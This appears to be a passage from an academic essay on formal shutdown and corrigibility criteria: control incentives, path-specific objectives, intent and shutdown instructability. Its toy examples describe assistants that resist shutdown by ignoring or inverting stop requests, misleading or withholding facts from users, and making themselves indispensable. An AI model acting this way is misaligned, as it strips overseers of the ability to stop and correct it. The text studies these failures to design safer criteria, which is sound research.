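E[R(X_d) | o] ≠ E[R | o]

where o is what the agent observes before it decides. In the example, X is the user's opinion, d is to show balanced posts, and the two sides are 4 and 9.

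The arrows in the diagram are often enough to rule out the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to the agent's utility. "Admits" means that at least one model with those arrows has the incentive. Whether a particular model has it also depends on the numbers. The recommender's diagram contains the path posts → opinion → clicks, so it admits the incentive on opinion. The user's earlier opinions also affect clicks, and the recommender would gain if it could choose them. But its posts cannot change those earlier opinions, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

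To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the user would make with their original opinions. By the figures above, inflammatory posts now earn 4 and balanced posts 6, so the recommender shows balanced posts. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and so to find posts the user likes. This works only if the predictions describe the original user. If the model learned from users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, rewarding predicted clicks could again give the recommender an incentive to shift opinions.

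### Applying the definition to shutdown

For shutdown, the variable of interest is the request H. The theorem covers only one decision, but the shutdown diagram has two. The usual remedy is to fix in advance how the agent will act at D2, which turns D2 into an ordinary variable and leaves D1 as the only decision. The diagram then admits an incentive to control H if the path D1 → H → D2 → S continues to the agent's own utility.

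For the chat assistant it does, since stopping ends the conversation. In the earlier example, with a payoff of 10 for shutting down, the assistant's best choice was the clinging opening, worth 50.5. If users asked to stop as often after that opening as after a plain one, it would be worth only 32.5, so the assistant has an incentive to control the request. With a payoff of 60 the path is the same, but the assistant has no such incentive, because it opens plainly and gets 60 whether or not the user stops it.

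The definition requires only that the two sides differ, so "no incentive to control H" rules out an incentive either to prevent the button press or to cause it. This is a causal reading of desiderata 2 and 3 together.

An agent without a control incentive can still fail desideratum 1, because disobedience can itself remove the incentive. If the assistant will open a new chat window whatever the user says, D2 does not depend on H, so the path is broken and the assistant has no reason to influence the request. Everitt and colleagues' concept of a response incentive fits obedience better. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would change its decision in response to some change in that variable, and they suggest that this may be desirable for a shutdown button. A designer would then want a response incentive on H at D2 but no control incentive on H at D1. The two conflict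 because an agent with a reason to respond to the request usually gets more or less utility depending on the request, and so has a reason to influence it.

### Path-specific objectives

One way round this conflict is to change how the agent scores its actions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method for parts of the world that they call "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for them and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. The agent counts every effect of its action on its utility except those that run through the delicate part. Applied to the shutdown request, the method has five steps:

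1. Fix the policy that the agent expects to follow later, at D2.
2. Choose a default first action, such as the plain opening.
3. Work out what each user would request under the default action.
4. Score every possible first action with the requests held at those values, while everything else responds to the action.
5. Take the action with the highest score.

Half the users ask the assistant to stop after a plain opening, so every opening is scored using this rate. With a payoff of 10, the plain opening scores 35, and the clinging and provoking openings score 32.5 each. The plain opening leads by 2.5 whatever the payoff, so the designer no longer has to match the payoff to the value of continuing. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on such an objective has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variables, because the modified model has no path from the action to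 them.

Utility indifference makes the agent plan as though nobody will press the button, whereas these scores include the conversations in which users ask to stop. Carey and Everitt describe a later design, causal indifference, as a path-specific objective that blocks the path from D1 to H. But if nobody would request shutdown under the default action, the agent again plans as though no request will come.

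An agent with a path-specific objective will not change the delicate variable on purpose, but it will respond if the variable changes for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route brings a reward of 1 and the short route 10, but a person is blocking the short one. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the scoring holds the person's position fixed, the short route is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route. Similarly, an agent with no incentive to lure an overseer away from the stop button might still take advantage of the overseer's absence.

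Step 3 is difficult outside a simulation because experiments generally cannot identify effects of this kind beyond a single time step. Designers therefore have to simulate the system or make further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the delicate variable tends to change on its own, or freezing that variable at its current value. Designers also need a correct causal diagram and have to decide which parts of the world count as delicate.

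### Incentive, intent and side effect

An agent can have an incentive to influence the request without intending to, and it can influence the request without either.

Intent concerns the reason for a choice. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines it roughly as follows: an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. The paper discusses two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track where it will kill one man. In the first version, the bystander would pull the lever even if this did not affect the man, so they do not intend his death. In the second, the side track loops back to the main line, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man.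 The bystander would have no reason to pull the lever if it made no difference to whether the trolley hit him, so they intend the collision. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the second version.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses a similar test. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it also brought about that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, since he would still start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

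Formally, an agent that follows a policy π intentionally causes an outcome if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

E[R under π] ≤ E[R under π′, with Y as it would be under π in the circumstances W]

Y is a set of variables that includes the one in question, and W specifies the circumstances in which each variable in Y stays fixed. Neither may contain anything unnecessary, which keeps side effects such as Alice's car out of Y.

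Suppose the chat assistant can open only plainly or by clinging, and shutting down is worth 50. The plain opening is worth 55 and the clinging one 54.5, so it opens plainly. A plain opening that led to as few requests as clinging does would be worth 59, so the assistant has an incentive to control the request. But it opens plainly because clinging wastes five minutes. Even if clinging led to as many requests as the plain opening, it would be worth only 52.5, and the plain opening would still be better. If clinging wasted only one minute, it would be worth 58.1, and the assistant would cling in order to influence the request. An assistant that doesn't intend to influence the request can therefore come to intend it when manipulation wastes less time, which is a reason to remove the incentive itself.

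A path-specific objective can still leave side effects. For example, an assistant with such an objective and the original payoff of 10 could choose a flattering opening. Users who do not stop it then stay for 70 minutes instead of 60, but flattery also cuts the share of users who ask it to stop from half to 10%. The scoring holds requests at the default rate, so flattery scores 40 and the plain opening scores 35. The assistant therefore flatters users to make the conversation longer, and the large drop in stop requests is a side effect.

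This happens because the objective blocks only the path through the request, not the one that runs from the opening through the user's mood to the length of the conversation. The designers could treat the user's mood as delicate too, but then the assistant would gain nothing by being good company. Farquhar and colleagues faced a similar choice in a simulated recommender. They treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence users' loyalty, because they considered it fine to build loyalty through good service.

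The definitions can also disagree about what an agent intends. Ward and colleagues imagine a video recommender that earns a reward when the user watches. Users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which brings the best possible reward, but the recommender cannot make them fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, as Ward and colleagues restate it, an agent intends to bring about an outcome when it intends to influence the variable, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no other possible outcome is better for it. By this definition, the recommender intends users to "watch" while asleep but not while awake. Ward and colleagues' own definition gives the opposite answer, because the recommender's choice of video affects only users who are awake. An instrumental control incentive does not distinguish the two cases, because it applies to watching as a variable and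 not to particular outcomes.

Their answer is also more useful for shutdown. An agent may benefit when its overseer is asleep and makes no requests, but if it cannot put the overseer to sleep, it should not count as intending that outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that both intent in this sense and the control incentive require a directed path from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility. Removing every such path through the request therefore rules out both.

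### Accidents, silence and neglect

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut even if you use it as a mallet.

Their simulated recommender shows what can happen without stability. It chose among ten types of article for ten types of user, and the simulation assumed that users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Accurate recommendations repeatedly show people the same topics, which shifts their preferences even if the system gains nothing from the shift. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

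Nobody has shown that people's decisions to request shutdown are stable in this sense. A single counterexample would disprove stability, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove it. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which an indifferent agent manipulates its overseer because manipulation happens to bring it reward in another way.

Removing the path also removes any motive to help the overseer decide well. Suppose the chat assistant could spend a minute reminding a student that they have been chatting for three hours and have an exam in the morning. If the reminder matters only because it might lead the student to stop, and the scoring holds the request fixed, the assistant would only lose a minute by giving the reminder, so it has no reason to. Carey and Everitt make this criticism of both utility indifference and causal indifference. The problem is hard to fix within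 the criterion, because an incentive to improve the overseer's decision by informing them is itself an incentive to influence the request. A fix would have to distinguish good influence from bad, which the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

A corroded wire between the button and the agent raises the same problem, because repairing it affects only whether requests arrive. Equipment used after a request, such as the brakes that bring a machine to a safe halt, is different because it can affect the agent's utility other than through H. Whether the agent maintains this equipment depends on the rest of its objective. Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to maintain it, while causal indifference leads the agent to prepare for shutdown.

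### Motives and behaviour

Like the 2015 desiderata, incentive definitions address the motive for manipulation, so nobody has to list every form deception might take. Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that removing a recommender's incentive to change people's preferences is easier than writing down which preferences people should have. The graphical test also works before anyone knows how strongly the variables affect one another, provided the diagram's arrows are right.

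The same feature prevents the test from distinguishing a weak incentive from a strong one. More seriously, the test assumes that an agent acts optimally for a known objective, while a trained system may have learned a different one. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end. A diagram with the coin as the agent's goal would have misdescribed its incentives.

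Ward and colleagues therefore also define intent in terms of behaviour. A tester guarantees an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. The CoinRun agent headed for the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. One could test the chat assistant by fixing the request so that the assistant's opening no longer affects it. If the assistant then stops clinging, it was clinging to influence the request; otherwise it had some other reason.

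Such tests can be hard to interpret. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it complied. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations: the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for, or the mention of C-4 may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm. They prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the one based on the agent's beliefs and utility if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and switches policies only for a strict gain. It is unclear how closely language models meet these conditions.

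Carey and Everitt define safe shutdown by the agent's behavior and its consequences. This is the safer choice for a trained system, because the diagram is better evidence about the objective its designers wrote than about the one it learned. Designers can still use incentive analysis to find out whether an objective rewards manipulation before anyone trains an agent on it.

### Verdict on the eight failures

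These verdicts apply to the criterion on its own, for an agent that acts optimally for the objective in the diagram. A design that meets the criterion may do better on some rows if it also rewards complete shutdown.

| Failure | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored request | Permitted | An agent that will ignore the request has no reason to influence it. |
| Blocked request | Excluded in part | The agent gains nothing by blocking requests, but may block them as a side effect of its task. |
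| Misled overseer | Excluded in part | The agent has no reason to lie in order to avoid a request. It may mislead by accident and need not volunteer information. |
| Self-caused shutdown | Excluded in part | The agent has no reason to provoke a request, but may do so by accident or switch itself off without one. |
| Surviving subagents | Permitted | Creating an unstoppable subagent need not affect the request. |
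| Neglected switch | Permitted | The agent gains nothing from a repair that only helps requests arrive. |
| Costly shutdown | Excluded in part | The agent has no reason to make itself indispensable just to avoid a request, but may become so through its work. |
| Useless agent | Permitted | An agent that gains nothing from any action has no incentive to control the request. |

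## Shutdown instructability: obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent with no incentive to control the shutdown request may still ignore it, and has no reason to keep the human informed. Carey and Everitt proposed shutdown instructability to address both problems. It is defined by what happens rather than by the agent's incentives. The agent must stop when the human asks, and the human must ask whenever stopping is the better option. Stopping must also, on average, leave the human no worse off than some neutral level. Carey and Everitt wanted a definition close to the informal idea of corrigibility but strong enough to give some guarantee about how the human fares.

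### The three conditions

The conditions build on the shutdown diagram, D1 → H → D2 → S → U, where U is the human's utility. Two more symbols make them easier to write:

- x is everything the human knows when deciding whether to request shutdown.
- U_off is the human's utility under do(S = 0), with the agent and all its subagents off. It includes any good or harm that the agent's first act has already done.

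A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets these conditions:

1. Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the agent and all its subagents shut down with certainty.
2. Vigilance: with probability one, if E[U | x] < E[U_off | x], then H = 0. The human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than shutting it down.
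3. Caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0. Averaged over everything that might happen, shutting the agent down leaves the human at or above the neutral level.

Carey and Everitt also define a weak version, which keeps vigilance and caution but replaces obedience with P(H = 0 and S ≠ 0) = 0. The agent then has to obey only the requests that actually occur. Suppose the chat assistant stops for irritated users but would open a new window if a contented user told it to stop. If contented users never tell it to stop, the assistant can be weakly instructable, but it fails the full version because do(H = 0) applies to contented users too.

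Vigilance describes what the human does, but it is a condition on the agent's policy because the agent affects what the human knows and how they respond. The expected value E[U | x] depends on what the agent will do, not on what the human expects it to do. A user who trusts a lying assistant may therefore act sensibly on their own beliefs and still not be vigilant. A vigilant human may also request shutdown more often than necessary. Someone who always requests it is vigilant however little they know, and better information about the agent's plans lets them request it less often and remain vigilant.

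Designers can choose where to set the neutral level, zero, because adding a constant to a utility function changes no decision. But their choice affects whether the assistant meets the caution condition. Suppose they set zero at the user's current quality of life, and the user has an illness that will get worse whatever the assistant does. Switching the assistant off then leaves the user below zero, so an assistant that has done nothing wrong can fail the condition. The designers can avoid this by setting zero at how well the user would have fared if the assistant had never existed.

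The diagram contains only one request, but Carey and Everitt treat it as a snapshot of a longer interaction. At any moment, D2 is the agent's current decision and D1 stands for everything it did before. An agent that stalls therefore violates obedience at the moment of the request, even if it stops later. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a looser definition, which counts an agent as not resisting shutdown as long as it eventually shuts down. The paper acknowledges that such an agent can delay shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, and calls shutdown instructability the stronger definition.

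Shutdown instructability depends on what counts as shutdown (S = 0). Carey and Everitt suggest that an agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user, but they leave the exact meaning open. Since a responsible handover takes time, someone also has to decide when a slow shutdown becomes a refusal.

### Why an instructable policy is beneficial

Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0, and their Proposition 6 states that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof has five steps:

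1. Sort the situations x that the human might be in. Call a situation bad if E[U | x] < E[U_off | x], so that the human would do better with the agent off.
2. In a bad situation, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent shuts down. The human therefore gets exactly what they would get with the agent off, and E[U | x] = E[U_off | x].
3. In every other situation, E[U | x] ≥ E[U_off | x], because otherwise the situation would be bad.
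4. The human therefore does at least as well in every situation as they would with the agent off. Averaging over all situations, weighted by their probabilities, gives E[U] ≥ E[U_off].
5. By caution, E[U_off] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

The fourth step works because the human learns x before the agent responds. Switching the agent off at S cannot change how likely each situation was, so both averages use the same weights.

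Obedience and vigilance alone guarantee that the human does at least as well as with the agent off. Caution is needed only for the last step, to guarantee that "off" is an acceptable fallback. This step uses only requests that the human actually makes, so the weak version is enough here. The full version matters if the human might have had other values or made other requests, which Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 addresses.

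The converse of Proposition 6 is false, as Nayebi points out. An assistant that ignores every request but happens to have only happy users is beneficial but not instructable. Nayebi also formalises corrigibility and shows that it is logically independent of net human benefit. An agent may respect its off switch perfectly while doing harm that nobody notices, or disable the switch and do a great deal of good.

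### Removing each condition in turn

In Carey and Everitt's own version of the chat example, a user is equally likely to like the conversation, which is worth +1, or to dislike it, which is worth −1. Shutdown is worth 0. With these numbers, an assistant that nobody could stop would average exactly 0 and still count as beneficial. The following invented payoffs make the failures visible by raising the cost of an unwanted conversation to 3:

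| Policy | User likes it | User dislikes it | Expected utility | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect users and obey | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | None |
| Ignore requests | +1 | −3 | −1 | Obedience |
| Mislead users | +1 | −3 | −1 | Vigilance |
| Make shutdown costly | +1 | −3 | −1 | Caution |

The first assistant leaves users to make up their own minds. Those who dislike the conversation tell it to stop, and it does. The second assistant's users are equally well informed, but it opens a new window when they tell it to stop.

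The third assistant would obey a shutdown request but never gets one, because it convinces every user that the conversation is good for them, which is false for half of them. Even a user who did not know which half they were in would lose 1 on average by continuing and nothing by stopping, so a vigilant user would stop.

The fourth assistant takes over everyone's medication reminders, and stopping it now leaves any user at −4. It would obey a request to shut down, and it hides nothing. Users who dislike it get −3 if it continues and −4 if it stops, so they leave it running. They are vigilant, because the condition compares continuing with shutdown, not with zero. The average of −1 is no worse than what users would get with the assistant off, as the first four steps of the proof require, but that guarantee is of little use to them now that shutdown is worth −4.

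Caution detects this only because U_off includes the effects of the agent's first act. Nayebi restates caution as requiring that immediate shutdown have non-negative value, averaged over the possible starting states. As written, that version does not depend on what the agent does next, so an assistant that was harmless to switch off on its first day would pass even if it then spent a year making itself indispensable.

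The payoffs also help explain why obedience and vigilance require a probability of one. Suppose the first assistant sometimes distracts users, so that a fraction p of those who dislike the conversation never ask it to stop. The expected utility becomes 0.5 − 1.5p, which is positive only if fewer than a third of them fail to ask. If an unwanted conversation has a utility of −3,000 instead of −3, the expected utility becomes 0.5 − 1,500p, which falls to zero when one in 3,000 fails to ask. The same calculation applies to an assistant that occasionally disobeys. No fixed tolerance for lapses is safe for every possible level of harm, so a definition that allowed one could not support Proposition 6.

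Vigilance with probability one is a demanding requirement for a human overseer, and Carey and Everitt expect that existing methods for keeping people informed will sometimes fall short of it. Carey (2024) still listed this as an open problem a year later in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, writing that the field needs a theory of how to assure vigilance, and in particular of how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know.

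### Vigilant but uninformed

Carey and Everitt's main worry about manipulation is that a powerful agent will use threats or deception, or withhold information, to avoid shutdown. They argue that an agent cannot do this if it is cautious and ensures vigilance. This is largely right for threats. If the assistant falsely claims that it will delete a user's photographs when stopped, and the user believes it, the user may fail to request a shutdown that would be harmless, which breaks vigilance. If the threat is real, shutdown becomes harmful, and caution limits how harmful the assistant can make it.

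The argument is weaker for withheld information. Vigilance depends on x, what the human actually knows, and the agent can affect x. Suppose that only one user in ten dislikes the conversation, with the same payoffs as before, and that users can't tell which group they are in unless the assistant shows them how much time they have spent talking. If it shows them, the unhappy users stop and the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it hides the figure, the expected value of continuing for a user who doesn't know their group is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. This is better than 0, so a vigilant user has no need to request shutdown.

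The secretive assistant meets all three conditions because it would obey a request, shutdown is harmless, and no user lets it run when what they know favours stopping it. Yet it has avoided shutdown by one user in ten, and each of those users loses 3. It could get the same result by telling every user the same reassuring lie, because the lie would carry no information about who was unhappy.

Vigilance limits what the assistant can gain by secrecy. When half of all users dislike the conversation, an uninformed user who continues can expect −1, so a vigilant user always stops. The assistant would get more conversation by being open. Vigilance prevents an agent from using secrecy to make the human worse off on average than shutdown would, but it does not entitle the human to the facts.

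### Comparison with the 2015 lists

Carey and Everitt think obedience covers the first requirement on the informal 2015 list, because the agent has to assist with shutdown when the human requests it. They think it also covers repair, because the shutdown mechanism must work for a request to have its effect on S, and the preservation of control, because S = 0 means that all subagents have stopped as well. They consider non-manipulation only partly covered.

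This mapping is reasonable for shutdown, although the informal list is broader. Soares and colleagues also wanted an agent to tolerate attempts to alter it, but the diagram includes only shutdown requests. Carey and Everitt reply that solving the simpler problem is probably key to solving the general one, since a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. Repair fits the definition better than it fits any of the incentive-based criteria. If a wire between the button and the agent corrodes, a request no longer leads to shutdown, and the agent fails obedience whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent therefore has to maintain the wire even if it gains nothing by doing so.

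Shutdown instructability permits manipulation if enough good comes with it. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. To use invented figures, if the cure benefits the human by 10 and the agent's extra computing power harms them by 4, the net benefit of continuing is 6, so a vigilant human lets the agent carry on. The agent may also manipulate people about matters other than shutdown, or change their moods and preferences. It may manipulate them into being vigilant, for instance by frightening a student about an exam so that they stop chatting, provided other good acts make up for the harm.

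Shutdown cannot undo manipulation that has already happened, so the resulting harm lowers E[U | x] and E[U_off | x] by the same amount and does not affect whether the human should request shutdown. Only caution limits this harm, by requiring that the agent has also done enough good, on average, to balance it. An agent that has already done a lot of good can therefore manipulate people more than a new agent can and still satisfy caution.

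The formal desiderata match the definition less closely. Shutdown instructability requires the agent to obey the button and to build only subagents that also obey it, which is the behaviour desiderata 1 and 4 are meant to produce. It requires only part of what desideratum 2 does. Vigilance applies only when the human would be better off with the agent off, so the assistant may prevent other shutdown requests. It could hide the stop command from everyone who benefits from the conversation, including those who would like to stop anyway, and still meet all three conditions.

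Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem similarly applies the ban on preventing requests only in specified circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary with the circumstances. People who value having a stop button, whether or not using it would be wise, lose something important under any such restriction.

### Behaviour, and whose behaviour

Unlike the 2015 lists, shutdown instructability does not refer to the agent's intentions or incentives, so Carey and Everitt consider it easier to test for.

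The advantage is clearest for obedience, because a tester can issue shutdown requests under many conditions and see whether the system stops. Such tests can show that a system is not obedient, but they can't prove that it obeys with probability one. Vigilance and caution are harder to test because both are defined in terms of the human's utility, so checking them requires some knowledge of human values.

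Causal diagrams can often rule out an incentive, but they do not help much with the three conditions. As Carey's thesis points out, the conditions depend on exactly how one variable responds to another, and a diagram shows only whether it may respond at all. An assistant that stops when told to continue and continues when told to stop can have the same diagram as an obedient one.

Defining shutdown instructability in terms of behaviour also has a drawback. An assistant that would mislead its users if it got the chance, but never gets one, can be shutdown instructable. It may stop being so as soon as someone moves it to a setting with more opportunities to mislead.

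Carey and Everitt also emphasise that shutdown instructability is a joint property of the agent and the human. The diagram allows the human to respond in any way, rational or not. If the respectful assistant from the table is given to people who are too tired or too young to notice that the conversation is bad for them, it behaves exactly as before, but half the users need to stop and do not, and the average falls from 0.5 to −1. A developer who tests a system in the laboratory can therefore show at most that it is shutdown instructable with a certain kind of user in a certain kind of interaction, and cannot assume that it will remain so for everyone who uses it.

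This is a sensible way to think about safety, but it makes the agent responsible for human weaknesses. If a user never requests anything, the agent can satisfy vigilance only by never doing worse than shutdown, given what that user knows, and the simplest way to do that is to switch itself off.

### An agent that is always off

Consider an assistant that shuts down as soon as anyone opens it, and suppose that this does no harm:

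- It is obedient, since it shuts down after every request and also without one.
- It ensures vigilance. Letting it "continue" and shutting it down come to the same thing, so E[U | x] is never below E[U_off | x], and the human never needs to ask.
- It is cautious, because being off is worth 0.

The assistant is therefore shutdown instructable, and it counts as beneficial because 0 ≥ 0. With the payoffs above, its users get 0.5 less than the respectful assistant would have given them. Carey and Everitt recognize that cautious agents can pass this way, and note that an agent that is cautious and always shuts down must be beneficial.

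The definition thus omits desideratum 5, that the agent otherwise pursue its normal task, and desideratum 3, that it not cause its own shutdown. The assistant could switch itself off, or it could bore every user until they said "stop", since a vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary. Only caution limits this, because an assistant would violate it by being so unpleasant that its users' average utility fell below zero.

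Separating safety from usefulness makes sense because a designer can then look for the most useful policy among those that meet the three conditions. But a shutdown instructable system may do no work at all. Switching off does not always meet the conditions either. A system that already runs an electricity network may do great damage by stopping abruptly, and would then fail caution.

### Caution is only an average

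Caution only requires shutdown to be acceptable on average across situations. In another invented example, the assistant has helped nine in ten users draw up a study plan that they can keep if it shuts down. It has taken over the tenth user's medication schedule and most of their day. That user is miserable with the assistant but would be in serious trouble if it shut down.

| | Nine users in ten | One user in ten | Average |
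|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant continues | +2 | −7 | 1.1 |
| Assistant shuts down | +1 | −8 | 0.1 |

The assistant is obedient because it stops whenever anyone asks. All users know which group they are in, and continuing is better than stopping for both groups, so users who don't ask it to stop are still vigilant. The assistant is cautious because shutdown is worth 0.1 on average. It is therefore shutdown instructable even though one user in ten is trapped, which is possible only because of the good it does the other nine.

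One possible reply is that U already reflects how much people dislike risk, as Carey and Everitt assume, so a sufficiently ruinous shutdown would pull the average below zero. This helps with very severe or very common harms, but any finite loss can still be outweighed if it is rare enough or if the agent does enough good elsewhere. And when the average runs over different people, one person's attitude to risk does not settle whether another person's gain makes up for the first person's loss.

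A stricter condition would require E[U_off | x] ≥ 0 in every situation x that can occur. The proof of Proposition 6 would then show that E[U | x] ≥ 0 in each of those situations, not just on average. The assistant in the example would fail this condition, because the users who depend on it know that they do. If they did not know, the condition would average their losses with the outcomes of everyone else who knew equally little, and would again miss them.

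Some systems may be unable to meet the stricter condition. A system that supports seriously ill patients, for example, may be unable to guarantee that shutdown is acceptable for each of them, however well it prepares. Its designers would then have to choose between the stricter condition, which the system cannot meet, and a weaker one that allows it to abandon a few patients.

### Verdict on the eight failures

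These verdicts apply to the full version of the criterion and assume that the designers have defined shutdown correctly. Under the weak version, an agent may have an unstoppable subagent or a broken switch as long as it never receives a request that would expose the flaw.

| Failure | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored request | Excluded | The agent must obey every request, including those the human would never in fact make. |
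| Blocked request | Excluded in part | A request must take effect once the human has made it. The agent may still keep the human from making one they do not need. |
| Misled overseer | Excluded in part | The agent may not mislead the human into letting it run when what they know favours shutdown. It may withhold facts if continuing looks better on average without them. |
| Self-caused shutdown | Permitted | The agent may switch itself off or provoke a request, provided that shutdown is acceptable on average. |
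| Surviving subagents | Excluded | Shutdown counts as complete only when every subagent has stopped. |
| Neglected switch | Excluded | If a fault would keep a request from taking effect, the agent is not obedient. |
| Costly shutdown | Excluded on average | Shutdown may still be ruinous in some situations if it does enough good in others. |
| Useless agent | Permitted | An agent that is always off meets all three conditions if being off is harmless. |

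## Shutdown alignment and non-obstruction

Shutdown instructability depends on a person asking the agent to stop at the right moments. Carey and Everitt also define shutdown alignment, for agents that judge for themselves when to stop. An agent is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asked. Non-obstruction is a further criterion that helps in judging whether people still control such an agent. It requires that the human would do at least as well with the agent running as with it shut down, even if the human's values and requests were different.

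As before, x is what the human knows when deciding whether to request shutdown, and U_off is their utility with the agent off. A policy is shutdown aligned if, for every situation x that can occur,

if E[U | x] < E[U_off | x], then P(S = 0 | x) = 1

This condition does not include the request H. The agent may treat a request as evidence of what the human wants, but it doesn't have to comply.

If the agent is certain to shut down in situation x, the human gets exactly U_off there, so E[U | x] cannot be lower than E[U_off | x]. An agent is therefore shutdown aligned if and only if E[U | x] ≥ E[U_off | x] in every situation that can occur. It follows, as in the proof of Proposition 6, that an agent that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial (Proposition 8).

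### Stopping at the right time without obeying

In Carey and Everitt's version of the chat example, half the users like the conversation (+1), half dislike it (−1), and shutdown is worth 0. If the assistant doesn't manipulate them, users who dislike the conversation tell it to stop, and the others let it continue. But the assistant can manipulate users into asking for the opposite.

Suppose it does this and then inverts every request. Users who like the conversation say "stop" and the assistant continues, while users who dislike it say "continue" and the assistant stops. The assistant shuts down exactly when it should, so it is shutdown aligned. Its users average 0.5, the same as with an assistant that left them alone and obeyed.

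The inverting assistant fails even the weak form of obedience, because it never stops for the half of its users who ask it to. It still ensures vigilance, which requires a request only where the human would do better with the agent off, because it has already stopped in all those cases.

The same is true of any shutdown-aligned agent, since the human never needs to ask. Conversely, an agent that is obedient and ensures vigilance is shutdown aligned, because whenever stopping is better, the human asks it to stop and it does. Every shutdown instructable agent is therefore shutdown aligned (Proposition 9). Shutdown instructability is equivalent to shutdown alignment plus obedience and caution.

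### When an aligned agent has to obey

An agent that can't read its users' minds has less room to disobey. Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 states that a shutdown-aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not shut down indiscriminately: P(S = 0) ≠ 1. This excludes an agent that is always off, which is aligned without knowing anything about the human. Such an agent trivially obeys every request anyway.
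2. Its decision determines whether it shuts down: P(D2 = S) = 1. This excludes an agent that decides to stop while its helper program keeps running, and one that decides to continue until someone pulls the plug.
3. It is uncertain about the human's values. If the human requests shutdown, or fails to request one they need, the agent's information must leave some chance that shutdown is the better option. This excludes the inverting assistant, which can work out from the reversed request that the user likes the conversation.
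4. It is cautious: E[U_off] ≥ 0. This excludes an agent that has made shutdown harmful on average. Since caution is part of weak instructability, the theorem assumes this part of its conclusion.

The theorem relies on alignment allowing no mistakes. An agent that carries on despite some chance that the human would be better off without it will sometimes carry on when it should have stopped. To be aligned, an uncertain agent must therefore stop when asked. The theorem establishes only weak instructability because it does not cover requests that never occur.

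The human never does worse with an aligned agent than with the agent switched off. So if the expected values in the uncertainty condition take into account what the agent will actually do, as those in the definition of alignment do, an aligned agent can meet the condition only if nobody ever asks it to stop. For the theorem to be interesting, the condition has to compare shutting down with carrying on regardless of the request.

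On that reading, however, an agent that knows more than the human can be an exception. Suppose nine in ten conversations with an assistant would harm the user and one would help. Users cannot tell which is which, so they always ask the assistant to stop. The assistant can tell, and it carries on only when the conversation would help. Its users get +1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the assistant is shutdown aligned, yet it ignores a tenth of all requests. The argument works if the human knows everything the agent bases its decision on, but many of the agents people would most like to control will know things their overseers do not.

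### If people had wanted something else

One way to test whether people control an agent is to ask what would happen if they changed their minds. Carey and Everitt take this idea from Alexander Turner, who proposed non-obstruction in 2020 as an underlying reason to want corrigible agents. Turner considers a range of goals people might have and asks whether switching an AI on would leave them less able to achieve any of those goals than leaving it off. In a comment on Turner's post, Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

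Formally, a policy weakly outperforms shutdown if E[U] ≥ E[U_off]. The inequality has to allow ties because an agent that is always off does exactly as well as shutdown.

The next step is to list ways the human could have been different. Each change replaces the human's utility function and, if necessary, the rule that determines their requests. For example, a user who liked the conversation might instead dislike it and tell the assistant to stop. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to the list if it does at least as well as shutdown after every change. The policy stays the same, so the agent can adapt to the new values only through what it observes, such as the request.

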